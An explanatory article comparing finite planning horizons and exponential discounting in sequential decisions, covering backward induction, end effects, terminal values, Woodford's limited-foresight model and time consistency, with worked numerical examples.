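# Finite planning horizons and exponential discounting in individual sequential decisions

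## Two ways to weigh the future

In a sequential decision problem, someone chooses repeatedly, and each choice changes what is available later. Examples include saving for retirement, looking for a job and steering a robot around an office. The decision maker needs a rule for how much future effects count today, and two rules are common in economics, operations research and computer science. With a finite planning horizon, the decision maker counts a set number of periods in full and ignores everything after them. With exponential (or geometric) discounting, the decision maker counts every future period, but weights each one a constant fraction less than the one before it.

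### The parts of the problem

Economists often teach finite planning horizons with the example of a cake, as Whelan (2025) does in *Finite-Horizon Deterministic Dynamic Programming*. A person can eat some of the cake each day until a set date, after which the rest can't be eaten. The more they eat today, the less they have for the remaining days.

A period is the stretch of time in which the person makes one choice, here a day. The state describes everything about the present situation that is relevant to the choices still to come. For the cake, the state is the amount x still on the plate. If the person eats a slice of size c, the next state is x − c. Utility is a number that measures how good one period is for the person. Whelan uses the logarithm of the slice, log c, under which each extra mouthful on the same day adds less than the last, so it is better to spread the cake over several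 days. A policy is a rule that gives a choice for every possible state, such as "eat a third of whatever is left".

A policy is more useful than a list of actions when chance affects the outcome. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 1999) describes an office robot that sometimes fails to move when it tries. Its designers cannot plan the right sequence of actions in advance because they do not know where the robot will be at each step. They can instead write a policy and judge it by its average result over the possible outcomes.

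The remaining ingredient is the weight w(k), which is how much utility received k periods from now counts today. The present has k = 0 and weight 1. If u(k) is the utility a plan brings k periods from now, then

value of the plan = w(0)·u(0) + w(1)·u(1) + w(2)·u(2) + …

### The two weight rules

A cutoff has one parameter, N, the number of periods that count, including the present one. The weight w(k) on a period k periods away is 1 for k up to N − 1 and 0 afterwards. Exponential discounting also has one parameter, the discount factor δ, which is between 0 and 1. Each further period of delay multiplies the weight by δ, so w(k) = δ^k. Here are the two rules with N = 10 and δ = 0.9.

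| Periods from now (k) | Weight with cutoff N = 10 | Weight with δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.59 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.35 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Total, all periods | 10 | 10 |
| Total, all periods after the present | 9 | 9 |

The cutoff gives 10 periods a weight of 1 each, for a total of 10. With a discount factor of 0.9, the weights after the present are the whole series multiplied by 0.9, so the total S satisfies S = 1 + 0.9·S, which gives S = 10. The general formula for the total is 1/(1 − δ), the effective horizon. Both decision makers therefore give the present a tenth of their total weight and differ only in how they distribute the rest. The discounter puts about 3.5 of the 10 units on periods beyond the cutoff, and correspondingly less on the nine periods just ahead.

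Some device such as a finite horizon or discounting is necessary when a problem has no end. If every period counted in full, a plan that yields 1 unit of utility per period and a plan that yields 2 would both have infinite total utility, so their totals could not rank them. Boutilier and colleagues note that discounting is a simple way to keep the total finite, but that a modeller should check whether it suits the problem.

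The choice of rule can change which plan is best. *Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Kaelbling, Littman and Moore of how machines learn to act from reward signals, gives an example with three routes and no further choices once the agent has set off. The first route gives a reward of 2 per step starting two steps from now, the second gives 10 per step starting five steps from now, and the third gives 11 per step starting six steps from now. With a cutoff of 5 steps, the totals are 6, 0 and 0, so the agent should take the first route. With δ = 0.9, the totals are 16.2, 59.0 and 58.5, so it should take the second. A cutoff of 10 steps gives 16, 50 and 44, which also favours the second route. With δ = 0.2, an effective horizon of only 1.25 steps, the first route is best again.

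### Fixed end dates and rolling cutoffs

Kaelbling and colleagues also point out that a decision maker can use a cutoff in two ways. One is to fix an end date, as with the cake that nobody may eat after day ten, so that ten periods count on day one but only one counts on day ten. The other is a rolling cutoff, where the decision maker always looks N periods ahead. A company works this way if it draws up a twelve-month plan in January, carries out the January part, and draws up a new twelve-month plan in February.

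Rolling cutoffs are common in business. *Rolling horizon procedures in nonhomogeneous Markov decision processes* (1992) reports that planners most often approximate a problem without an end by solving one finite problem after another. *A theory of rolling horizon decision making* (1991) explains this largely by the cost of forecasting, which makes it sensible to forecast a limited period and update the forecast later.

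The two uses invite different objections. If a deadline is real, zero weight after it is correct, because the cake will be worth nothing on day eleven. But there may be no fixed end date, or nobody may know it, a point Kaelbling and colleagues make about agents whose lifetime is uncertain. A rolling cutoff needs no end date, but the eleventh period will arrive and will matter when it does, so its zero weight comes only from the planner's method. A rolling cutoff can also lead the planner to drop a plan that looked best the day before, which economists call time inconsistency.

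### Working back from a last period

When the end date is fixed, the standard method is backward induction, solving the last period first and then stepping back one period at a time. Sargent and Stachurski (2024) explain in *Dynamic Programming* that the method starts there because the last period has no future to consider.

Without discounting, the person eats whatever cake is left on the last day, so having x on that day is worth log x. On the day before, the person picks the slice c that maximises log c + log(x − c), which is half of x. Entering that day with x is therefore worth 2·log x plus a constant. One day earlier still, the person maximises log c + 2·log(x − c), and the best slice is a third. In general, with n days left, the best slice is 1/n of what remains. Over ten days the person eats a tenth of the cake, then a ninth of the remainder, then an eighth, and so on, so all ten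 slices are equal.

The resulting policy depends on the date. Someone with 300 grams of cake left should eat 100 grams if three days remain but 30 grams if ten remain, even though the state (the amount of cake) is the same. A modeller can also combine a discount factor with a fixed end date, as Whelan does. The share of the remaining cake to eat with n days left is then 1/(1 + δ + δ² + … + δ^(n−1)), which still changes with n.

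In the robot example of Boutilier and colleagues, the best action depends on how many steps are left. A letter is waiting and the user has asked for coffee. The robot earns 1 for each step at which no mail is waiting and 3 for each step at which no coffee request is outstanding. Each fetch or delivery attempt takes one step. Fetching and mail delivery always succeed, but coffee delivery succeeds only 30 percent of the time. With two steps left, the robot should fetch the mail, which has an expected reward of 1, against 0.9 for the coffee. With three steps left, it should fetch the coffee, because it has time for two delivery attempts and the expected reward is 2.43, against 2 for the mail.

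### Solving a problem that has no last period

An exponential discounter with an unlimited future has no last period to work back from. Sargent and Stachurski stress that this makes the problem harder to justify mathematically but simpler to describe, since the decision maker faces an infinite future on every date and need not track how many periods remain. They add that an infinite horizon means only that people have no specific date on which they stop, not that they live forever.

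Let V(s) be the value of being in state s and choosing as well as possible from then on. It satisfies one line, the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

V(s) = max[u + δV(s′)]

Here u is the utility of the present choice, s′ is the state that choice leads to, and "max" means that the decision maker takes the choice with the largest total. If chance affects the next state, V(s′) is an average over the possibilities. Backward induction uses a similar equation, but there V also depends on the number of periods left, so it differs from date to date. In the discounted equation, the same V is on both sides and the date does not appear, so the best choice depends only on the state. Boutilier and colleagues credit the general result to Ronald Howard, who showed in 1960 that such problems always have a best policy that does not depend on the date.

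For the cake with log utility and δ = 0.9, V(x) is 10·log x plus a constant, where 10 is the total weight on all periods. The person therefore maximises log c + 9·log(x − c), so the best slice is a tenth of what is left, today and on every later day. Whelan's formula tends to the same share, 1 − δ, as the number of remaining days grows.

A person with a rolling cutoff of 10 also eats a tenth of the remaining cake every day, because ten days are always in view. So the two people behave identically in this example, and after ten days each still has about 35 percent of the cake. But the discounter plans from the start to eat a little less each day, while the person with the cutoff plans each morning to finish the cake in ten equal daily slices. That person never finishes it, because the ten-day plan starts again every morning.

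This agreement depends on logarithmic utility. QuantEcon's online economics lecture *Optimal Savings I* uses a utility function with adjustable curvature γ, which is higher for people who care more about even consumption. The best share of the remainder for a discounter to eat each day is then 1 − δ^(1/γ), and γ = 1 is the logarithmic case. At γ = 2, the discounter eats only about 5 percent of the remainder a day, while the rolling planner still eats 10 percent.

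Few problems have a neat formula like this, so a computer usually solves the Bellman equation by starting with any guess for V, putting it into the right-hand side, taking the result as the new guess, and repeating. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most δ, so the guesses converge to the true V. If the first guess is zero everywhere, the result after n rounds is what backward induction gives for a discounted problem with n periods left.

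Sargent and Stachurski use job search as an example. An unemployed worker receives one wage offer per period and either keeps that job permanently or turns it down and collects unemployment pay. Suppose offers of 20 and 60 are equally likely and unemployment pay is 10. With a fixed end date and no discounting, the worker should accept 20 in the last period, since the alternative is 10. With two periods left, the worker should refuse 20, because accepting brings 40 in total, while refusing brings 10 now and an average of 40 next period. With δ = 0.9 and no end date, accepting 20 is worth 200 and refusing it is worth about 509, so the worker refuses 20 in every period until 60 is offered.

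### Where exponential discounting came from

The economist Paul Samuelson proposed the discounted sum in 1937, in an article called "A Note on Measurement of Utility". Fievet (2021) shows in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility* that Samuelson mainly wanted to measure utility on a proper scale by watching how a person spreads income over time, and that the discount rate was one of the assumptions that made this possible. Samuelson took the rate to be constant "for simplicity". The original formula combined discounting with a fixed, finite end date.

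In the article, Samuelson calls it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximise such a sum, and disavows any connection between its notion of utility and welfare. Samuelson also worried that the formula makes satisfaction at each moment depend only on consumption at that moment. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) quotes a later remark by Samuelson that the wine a person drank yesterday, and will drink tomorrow, can affect how that person trades wine for milk today. This objection applies equally to a model with a cutoff, which also adds up periods one by one. A modeller can often get around it by including more in the state, such as yesterday's wine, but this makes the problem larger.

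Economists adopted the formula anyway. Frederick and colleagues attribute this to its simplicity and its resemblance to compound interest, since no evidence then showed that people behave this way. It gained further standing when Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, derived a preference for earlier satisfaction from a few postulates about how a person ranks consumption over an infinite future. Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, repaired some technical gaps and restated the two central axioms. The first is that trade-offs between today and tomorrow do not depend on what comes later. The second is that if two programmes begin with the same period, dropping it and moving everything else forward by one does not change their ranking. With some technical conditions, these axioms imply exponential discounting.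 A cutoff of 10 satisfies the first axiom but violates the second, because a difference in the eleventh period does not affect the ranking until the shared first period is dropped and the difference moves up to the tenth.

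## What the abrupt drop at a cutoff does to choices

With a cutoff of 10, a benefit nine periods away counts in full, but the same benefit ten periods away counts for nothing. If the cutoff is a fixed date, people run down their resources as it approaches. If it rolls forward each period, they ignore anything that happens only beyond it, however large.

### Running things down before an end date

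Suppose a machine develops one new fault in every period. Repairing that fault at once costs 4.5 and prevents a loss of 1 in every later period. If the owner skips the repair, the loss recurs permanently, and losses from different faults add up.

With a fixed end date after period 10, a service in period 1 prevents nine losses, one in each of periods 2 to 10. A service in period 5 prevents five, which still justifies the cost. A service in period 6 prevents only four, so the owner stops servicing the machine, and it has five faults at the end of period 10. An owner with δ = 0.9 and no end date faces the same choice in every period. Each service saves 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 + … = 9 in discounted later losses, twice its cost, so this owner always services the machine.

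| Period | Value of a service with a fixed end date after period 10 | Value with a rolling cutoff of 10 | Value with δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 5 | 5 | 9 | 9 |
| 6 | 4 | 9 | 9 |
| 10 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

An owner with a rolling cutoff of 10 periods also services the machine every time, because the plan always includes nine later periods. The neglect therefore comes from the shrinking number of periods left.

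Operations researchers call such distortions end effects. *Optimising for the long game* (2025), a paper on models for planning energy systems, describes how they make a model's choices more short-sighted as it nears the end of its horizon. If a power station is built late in the plan, the model counts its whole installation cost but only a few years of its earnings. McCarl and Spreen (1997), in *Multi-Year Dynamics and Linear Programming*, give the example of a firm whose trucks last six years. If its plan covers seven years, the firm has little reason to buy a truck in the sixth, since most of the truck's working life lies outside the plan. Investment in the last year, which Porter (1970) described as incongruous, has no purpose in the plan because it only creates capacity for later output.

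An organisation that plans in consecutive blocks can repeat the mistake indefinitely. If the machine's owner draws up a new ten-period plan in period 11, servicing resumes for five periods and then stops again.

Modellers often use discounting to reduce end effects. It gives the last periods less weight, so the earliest choices depend less on what happens at the end, but it does not prevent the run-down. Suppose the owner has δ = 0.9 and a fixed end date after period 10. A service in period 4 prevents six losses, which are worth only 4.2 in total when discounted. The owner therefore stops servicing after period 3, two periods earlier than without discounting.

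Running things down is correct if the decision maker's interest ends on a known date. Someone who leases the machine for ten periods and can return it in any condition should stop servicing it after period 5, because servicing it in period 6 would cost 4.5 and save only 4. But such cases are rarer than they seem. An owner who plans to sell the machine after period 10 still has an interest in its condition, because a buyer will pay less for a machine with five faults. Leasing companies often require customers to return equipment in working order, which gives customers a reason to keep servicing it. McCarl and Spreen note that most planning models do not describe a situation in which all activity stops at the end.

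### What a rolling cutoff leaves out

Suppose that planting a tree costs 4.5 and yields fruit worth 2 in every period, starting ten periods after planting. A planner with a rolling cutoff of 10 counts only delays 0 to 9, in which the tree yields nothing. Planting therefore looks like a loss of 4.5, and would even if the fruit were worth 2,000 per period. In every later period, the first harvest from a new tree is still ten periods away, so the planner never plants.

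With δ = 0.9, a yield of 2 in every period is worth 20 when the harvests begin. Ten periods earlier it is worth 20 × 0.9^10, or about 7, so the discounter plants.

A distant fixed end date does less damage here than the rolling cutoff, which produces the same wrong decision every time. If the fixed end date is 30 periods away, a tree planted in period 1 has time for 20 harvests. The planner keeps planting through period 18, when a new tree still has time for three harvests, worth 6 in total, and then wrongly stops.

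A planner with a cutoff ignores losses beyond it in the same way. With a rolling cutoff of 10 periods, the planner would accept 1 today even if it meant losing 1,000 ten periods from now. One period later, the planner would count the loss but would already have made the bargain. A discounter with δ = 0.9 would value the loss at about 349 today and refuse.

Most choices have effects on both sides of the cutoff, so the error is usually one of degree. In the cake problem with logarithmic utility, a person with δ = 0.9 and a rolling cutoff of 10 eats about 15 percent of the remaining cake each day, instead of the 10 percent that is best without a cutoff. The cutoff removes every reason to leave cake for the eleventh day ahead or later. Magris and Onori, in *A monetary model of growth with limited foresight*, find a similar shortfall in a model of a whole economy, where households that live forever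 but plan for a finite number of periods build up too little capital. The economy's growth path approaches the perfect-foresight path as the planning horizon lengthens.

### Adding a terminal value

The main fix is to add a terminal value at the cutoff, a number that represents the value of everything after it. Suppose the machine's owner has δ = 0.9 and plans only to period 10, but the machine will keep running. Each fault the owner has prevented will then save 1 in every period from 11 onward, and in period 11 those savings are worth 10. So the owner adds 10 per prevented fault, discounted back from period 11.

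A service in period 6 now prevents four losses inside the plan, worth about 3.1 in total, and also earns the terminal value, worth 10 × 0.9^5, or about 5.9. The sum is 9, the same as the service is worth with no end date. In period 10, the savings inside the plan are zero and the terminal value is worth 9. The owner therefore services the machine in every period and no longer lets it run down.

This calculation needs a discount factor below 1, because the total would otherwise be infinite. Energy Exemplar's *LT Plan End Effects Method*, a documentation page for planning software, describes the same requirement. Users can either ignore the time after the horizon or assume that the last year repeats forever, and the second option requires a nonzero discount rate.

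The general method is to split an endless problem into one that covers the first T periods and another that begins at time T and never ends, as Grinold does in *Approximation of Optimal Solutions for Infinite Horizon Linear Programs*. The two are connected by the state that the first leaves behind, such as the number of faults in the machine or trees in the orchard. If the planner knows what each possible state is worth at time T, solving the short problem gives the right choices for the long one. *Infinite-Horizon Optimality in an Equipment Replacement and Capacity Expansion Model* applies a version of this approach to a firm that must choose equipment to meet a known demand, starting from a finite problem that includes a value for the equipment left at the end.

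The ideal terminal value is therefore the function V in the Bellman equation. *Learned Terminal Costs for Short-Horizon Model Predictive Control of Autonomous Trucks* (2026) points out that with this function a planner makes the best choices for any horizon, even a single step, as long as no constraints apply beyond the horizon. But finding V means solving the endless problem, which the cutoff was meant to avoid.

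In practice, planners estimate terminal values, and a poor estimate can bring the end effect back. McCarl and Spreen show this with a farmer who makes a five-year plan for 700 acres of wheat and strawberries. Strawberries occupy the land for three years and yield nothing in the first. The model assigns a terminal value of $160 to an acre of strawberries planted in the last year, but that acre would earn $700 in the following year and $680 in the year after, before allowing for the land and water it uses. In the solution, the farmer plants no strawberries in the last two years. McCarl and Spreen calculate that the terminal value would have to be at least $490 to make planting in the fifth year worthwhile.

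They suggest estimating a better figure from what an extra unit of the same stock is worth in the early years of the model's own solution, when the end is still far off. Instead of setting a price, a planner can require a minimum stock at the end. Porter reported that the most common device in planning models was to make investment in the final year depend on output in that year. Each method relies on a guess about what happens after the cutoff. McCarl and Spreen consider terminal values much harder to specify than starting conditions, because specifying them involves forecasting.

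The estimate of the terminal value need not be exact. In the tree example, a tree that is about to bear fruit is worth 20. With δ = 0.9 and a rolling cutoff of 10, the planner multiplies its estimate of this value by 0.35, so it plants whenever the estimate is above about 12.9. An estimate a third too low still leads to the right choice. According to the truck paper, the same holds for control systems, where even a few steps of planning correct much of the error in the terminal value, and more steps reduce it further.

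But the estimate has to depend on the right features of the state. If the planner values only the money in hand at the cutoff, and not the young trees, planting still looks like a loss of 4.5.

### Woodford's model of limited foresight

People who plan their spending also need a terminal value, and Woodford (2018), in *Monetary Policy Analysis when Planning Horizons are Finite*, proposes that they learn it from experience. The model follows the design of programs that play chess and go. Such a program examines the positions it can reach within a limited number of moves and scores them with a function based on the results of many earlier games. It plays the first move of the best sequence and searches again at its next turn.

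In Woodford's model, a household chooses its spending for N periods to maximise

u(0) + δu(1) + … + δ^(N−1)·u(N−1) + δ^N·v(B)

B is the wealth the household expects to have at the cutoff, and v(B) is its estimate of what that wealth is worth. Because the cutoff is rolling, the household may not keep to its plan.

Woodford assumes at first that the economy has been stable for a long time and that households have learned a value function that is correct for those conditions. Leaving inflation aside, it is

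v(B) = u(normal income + (1 − δ)·B) / (1 − δ)

The household expects to spend its normal income plus a fixed share of its wealth in every period after the cutoff. With δ = 0.9 and wealth of 50, it would spend 5 more than its income each period. Dividing the utility of one such period by 1 − δ multiplies it by 10, the effective horizon.

The value function is deliberately crude because, Woodford argues, people could not learn a separate value for each of the many situations they might reach, so they group situations by a few features. In the basic model, the only feature is wealth. Planning ahead can use everything the household knows about its present circumstances, including newly announced policies, but the work grows quickly with the number of periods. The household therefore plans the near future in detail and relies on past averages for later periods.

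As long as conditions stay stable, this household behaves exactly like one that plans over an infinite future, but it behaves differently when something new happens. Suppose a central bank promises to hold interest rates unusually low for a set time. Low rates encourage people to spend now, and in the standard model with infinite planning, a long enough promise can raise spending and inflation today by any amount, which economists regard as implausible. In Woodford's model, the effect stops growing once the promise covers all N periods of the plan, because v(B) does not reflect the announcement. The terminal value removes the drop for familiar consequences, such as having more wealth, but the household still fully considers unfamiliar consequences up to the cutoff and ignores them beyond it.

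A cutoff also changes how households respond to government payments. Suppose the government pays a household 10 now and recovers the money, with interest, through a tax fifteen periods later. A household that plans over an infinite future saves the 10 to pay the tax, so its spending does not change, a result economists call Ricardian equivalence. A household with N = 10 does not foresee the tax, and its value function, learned before the policy existed, does not account for it either. With δ = 0.9, the household treats the 10 as ordinary wealth and spends about 1 of it immediately. Woodford and Xie (2021) show in *Fiscal and Monetary Stabilization Policy at the Zero Lower Bound* that such payments can therefore support spending in a crisis, even when interest rates cannot fall any further.

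Lustenhouwer and Mavromatis (2023), in *The Effects of Fiscal Policy When Planning Horizons are Finite*, reach a different conclusion about output. Their households also ignore taxes that fall beyond the planning horizon. With a horizon of 20 quarters, much of the tax that follows a government payment falls outside the plan, so households treat the bonds they accumulate as wealth and expect to spend considerably more near the end of the plan. But they also expect this extra spending to raise prices and lead the central bank to raise interest rates, so they invest less in the meantime and output falls. It falls for horizons below about 60 quarters, and falls most at about 15. The results probably differ partly because households in Woodford and Xie's model can save only in one kind of bond, while those of Lustenhouwer and Mavromatis also invest in productive capital, which higher interest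 rates discourage.

Lustenhouwer and Mavromatis's model also helps show when a terminal value is good enough. Their discount factor is 0.99 per quarter, so about four-fifths of the total weight lies beyond the cutoff for a household planning 20 quarters ahead, and more than a third does for one planning 100 quarters ahead. Yet households with the longer horizon behave almost exactly as if they planned forever. The terminal value assumes that the economy has returned to normal by the time the plan ends. This is nearly true after 100 quarters but not after 20, because the debt and the taxes that pay for it remain.

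### Learning a better terminal value

A household whose circumstances have changed permanently will eventually notice that its old estimates are wrong. In Woodford's model, it calculates each period the value of wealth implied by its current plan and moves its previous estimate part of the way towards that value.

Suppose a household with δ = 0.9 has long received a utility of 1 per period, so it values the future beyond the cutoff at 10. Its utility then rises permanently to 2, which makes the correct value 20. With N = 10, the ten periods in the plan are worth about 13.0 and the old terminal value adds 10 × 0.35, or about 3.5, for a total of about 16.5. If the household moves its estimate halfway towards this total, the new estimate is about 13.3. After ten such revisions it is about 19.8. A longer plan speeds up the correction because less of each new total comes from the old estimate.

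Learning greatly changes predicted behaviour. Xie (2019), in *Fiscal and Monetary Policy Interaction under Limited Foresight*, considers a one-time government payment to households, financed entirely by debt. The calculation uses planning horizons and a speed of learning that other researchers estimated from US data. The payment raises output by a discounted total of 0.94 times its size if households never revise their value functions, but by only 0.27 times if they do, because they gradually account for the taxes they did not foresee.

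But learning does not always lead to a correct terminal value, because other people's choices also affect what a household experiences. Woodford considers a central bank that fixes its interest rate permanently below the normal level. Households spend more and inflation rises. Their revised value functions then lead them to spend still more, which raises inflation again. The value functions never settle, and in the model inflation keeps accelerating until the central bank abandons the policy.

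## Why a rolling cutoff abandons its own plans

The cake eater with a rolling cutoff of 10 days plans on Monday to finish the cake in ten equal daily slices. On Tuesday, they plan to finish the rest in ten smaller ones. The plan changes only because a day has passed, which raises the weight on the eleventh day, counting from Monday, from 0 to 1.

Time consistency means that a plan judged best today is still judged best later if nothing unexpected happens. Changing course in response to news does not violate it, since someone who cancels a picnic because of rain may be following a policy that already covered rain. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1955) asked whether a person who could reconsider a spending plan at later dates would "abide by it or disobey it". Strotz left all uncertainty out of the problem so that news could not be the reason for disobeying,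 and concluded that people will generally disobey.

### A reward that grows with waiting

The cake planner at least eats some cake every day, but *General Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) gives an example in which a rolling cutoff leads to the worst possible result. At each step t, an agent can either wait and receive nothing or stop and collect a reward of t/(t + 1), which is 1/2 at step 1, 2/3 at step 2, and 3/4 at step 3. The agent can collect only once.

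Suppose the agent has a rolling cutoff of 2, so it counts only the present step and the next one. At step 1, it can take a reward of 1/2 now or 2/3 at step 2, so it waits, intending to stop at step 2. At step 2, it can take 2/3 now or 3/4 at step 3, so it waits again. The next reward is always larger than the present one, so the agent always plans to stop at the next step, never does, and earns nothing.

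A longer cutoff does not help. With a cutoff of 10, the agent plans at step 1 to collect 10/11 at step 10, but at step 2 it plans to collect 11/12 at step 11 instead. The agent collects a reward only with a cutoff of 1, when it considers just the present step and takes 1/2 immediately.

An agent with δ = 0.9 and no cutoff compares 0.5 for stopping at once with 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6 for waiting one step, 0.81 × 3/4 = 0.6075 for waiting two, and 0.729 × 4/5 = 0.583 for waiting three. It plans to wait two steps and stop at step 3, and it still wants to stop when it gets there.

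| Stop at step | Reward | Value judged at step 1 | Value judged at step 2 | Value judged at step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.500 | | |
| 2 | 2/3 | 0.600 | 0.667 | |
| 3 | 3/4 | **0.6075** | **0.675** | **0.750** |
| 4 | 4/5 | 0.583 | 0.648 | 0.720 |

Each move to the right divides the values by 0.9, which leaves their order unchanged. Waiting one step reduces a reward's value by a tenth, so the agent waits only if the next reward is at least 11.1 percent larger. The increase from 2/3 to 3/4 is 12.5 percent, but the increase from 3/4 to 4/5 is only 6.7 percent, so the agent stops at 3/4. An agent with δ = 0.95 needs an increase of only 5.3 percent, so it waits one step longer and takes 4/5.

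An agent that counts every step equally up to a fixed end date at step 10 does better still. At every step, its best option is to wait until step 10, when it collects 10/11. This depends on the end date staying fixed. If the agent's rule is to move the end date ten steps later each time that date arrives, it will also wait forever.

### A test for time consistency

Lattimore and Hutter found a test that separates the rules that keep to their plans from the rules that don't. It needs notation that tracks both the date of the decision and the date of the reward, so let W(j, t) be the weight that the decision maker gives on date j to utility received on date t. Their theorem is that a rule is time consistent in every decision problem exactly when, for each later date j, there is a positive number α such that

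W(j, t) = α·W(1, t) for every date t from j onward.

At each date, the weights on the remaining periods must be proportional to the original weights on those periods, with a factor α that may differ from one date to another. Lattimore and Hutter assume that the agent has finitely many actions and observations, that each reward is between 0 and 1, and that very distant rewards add almost nothing to the total.

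| Rule | Weights on dates 2, 3, 4, 5, judged on date 1 | The same weights, judged on date 2 | Proportional? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling cutoff of 2 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | No |
| Fixed end date after date 4 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | Yes, α = 1 |
| δ = 0.9 | 0.9, 0.81, 0.729, 0.656 | 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 | Yes, α = 1/0.9 |

The rolling cutoff fails because the weight on date 3 rises from 0 to 1, and no multiple of 0 is 1.

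Proportional weights are enough to keep the original plan optimal. Suppose the decision maker has followed the best plan up to date j and now reconsiders. All the plans still available share the same past, so they differ only in their utilities from date j onward. On date j, a plan's value is the sum of W(j, t)·u(t) over the remaining dates. If the weights are proportional, this equals α times the sum of W(1, t)·u(t) over those dates, which is what the remaining part of the plan was worth on date 1. Because α is positive and the same for every plan, the plans rank the same way on both dates. The rest of the original plan was the best continuation when judged on date 1, since otherwise swapping in a better one would have improved the whole plan, so it is still the best on date j. If chance affects the outcomes, the same argument applies to averages.

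Conversely, Lattimore and Hutter show that if the weights are not proportional, there is a problem in which the decision maker changes plans. Without proportionality, the relative weights of some two future dates must change as time passes. Suppose that on date 1 the later of these dates has 0.5 times the weight of the earlier one, but on date j it has 0.7 times the weight. The decision maker can choose between a reward of 0.6 on the earlier date and a reward of 1 on the later date. On date 1 the decision maker prefers the 0.6, because the later reward is worth only 0.5 in comparison. On date j the later reward is worth 0.7, so the decision maker prefers to wait.

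A rule that fails the test will therefore abandon its plans in some problems, though not necessarily in all of them.

### Why only the exponential rule passes if weights depend on delay

Strotz had already settled the case in which the weight on a future period depends only on how far away it is. The result follows from the theorem in a few lines. If weights depend only on delay, then W(j, t) = w(t − j), with w(0) = 1. Comparing date 2 with date 1, the test requires a positive α such that

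w(t − 2) = α·w(t − 1) for every t from 2 onward.

Setting t = 2 gives w(0) = α·w(1), so α = 1/w(1). If δ denotes the discount factor w(1), the requirement becomes w(k + 1) = δ·w(k) for every delay k, so w(2) = δ² and, in general, w(k) = δ^k. No other rule based on delay alone is time consistent. Every rolling cutoff longer than one period is therefore time inconsistent, and so is hyperbolic discounting, as a later section explains.

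Strotz's proof treats time as continuous and considers a person who spreads a fixed stock of consumption over a period. The person keeps to the plan only if the weight on future consumption falls at a constant proportional rate with delay. In Strotz's example, if the relative importance of 1957 and 1958 is the same in 1957 as it was in 1956, a person dividing consumption between those two years will make the same decision in 1957 as in 1956.

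The derivation alone does not require δ to be below 1. Equal weights on every period (δ = 1) also pass the test, but then the sum over infinitely many periods may be infinite.

A fixed end date is time consistent but not exponential. This is compatible with the result because its weights depend on the calendar date and not on delay. Strotz illustrates the distinction with a glass of champagne on 26 September. A person might give it extra weight because the date is near, or because it is a birthday. Only the weight due to nearness changes as the date approaches. The end of a lease is like the birthday, because its date stays the same whenever the tenant thinks about it. A rolling cutoff is always the same distance away, so its date moves every day.

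Any set of weights attached to calendar dates produces consistent plans. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, discusses a rule that gives date t a weight of 1/t². On date 1, the next date has 25 percent of the current date's weight. This rises to 83 percent on date 10 and 98 percent on date 100. The decision maker looks further ahead with age but never departs from the original plan, because that plan already allows for the change. Hutter notes that people may be similar, since they seldom plan for more years than they have already lived.

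Peitler (2023), in *Axiomatizing Preferences over Varying Time Horizons*, examines which rules are possible for a person who knows when their last period will be. Peitler's two main conditions are that choices about the next few periods do not depend on the past or on how many unaffected periods follow, and that the person ranks two futures the same way before and after the present outcome arrives. If there are more than two periods and the person cares about the order in which outcomes arrive, these conditions imply exponential weights up to the end date, with the same δ throughout. If the person does not care about order, a plain sum up to the end date satisfies the conditions. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, choose a plain sum over a fixed lifetime so that the artificial agents they study will be time consistent.

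### Planning around a change of mind

Strotz did not think people should stick to an old plan just because it once looked best. If a person's judgement has changed, following the old plan is not obviously more rational than replacing it. In the cake example, Monday's plan would leave no cake after ten days, while replanning leaves about 35 percent of it, which benefits the person on later days at the expense of earlier ones. But in the stopping problem, replanning never benefits the agent, because it earns nothing and at every step the agent would rather see its current plan carried out.

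Strotz describes two responses for a person who foresees the problem. The first is to restrict one's later choices, as Ulysses does in the *Odyssey* when he asks his crew to tie him to the mast. If the agent with a cutoff of 2 could commit at step 1 to stopping at step 2, it would collect 2/3.

The second response is to accept that the plan will change and choose the best plan that one will actually follow. Lattimore and Hutter analyze this by treating the agent at each step as a separate player. Suppose the agent expects to stop at step 4 if it gets that far. At step 3 it would then wait, because 4/5 is more than 3/4. At step 2 it knows it would get nothing at step 3 if it waited, and it ignores step 4, so it stops and takes 2/3. At step 1 it waits for that 2/3. Here the agent stops at even steps and waits at odd ones.

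The opposite pattern, in which the agent stops at odd steps, is equally stable and leads it to take 1/2 immediately. Lattimore and Hutter suggest that the agent could choose the better pattern at step 1, since it moves first. But they see having more than one stable pattern as another reason to use a time-consistent rule from the start.

An exponential discounter can also abandon its own plans if its discount factor changes. In the stopping problem, an agent that uses δ = 0.9 at step 1 and δ = 0.95 from step 2 onward plans to take 3/4 but ends up taking 4/5. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* also treats such a decision maker as a series of players, because the objective differs at each step.

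### Waiting forever without a cutoff or a discount factor

An agent can also postpone forever without changing its plans. Hutter considers an agent that counts all future rewards equally and can collect a single reward of (k − 1)/k by acting at step k. If the agent lives for a known number of steps, it should act at the last one. If its lifetime is unlimited, it never acts, because waiting another step always increases the reward. It therefore earns nothing, although it could have collected a reward as close to 1 as it liked.

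This agent passes the test of proportional weights, because every weight is 1 on every date. But it has no best plan, because acting at step 100 is better than acting at step 99, acting at step 101 is better still, and so on, while never acting is worse than any of them. The agent with a rolling cutoff does have a best plan at each step, but it abandons that plan at the next. Lattimore and Hutter's assumption about very distant rewards excludes Hutter's example from their theorem, because without a discount factor the reward for waiting does not fade.

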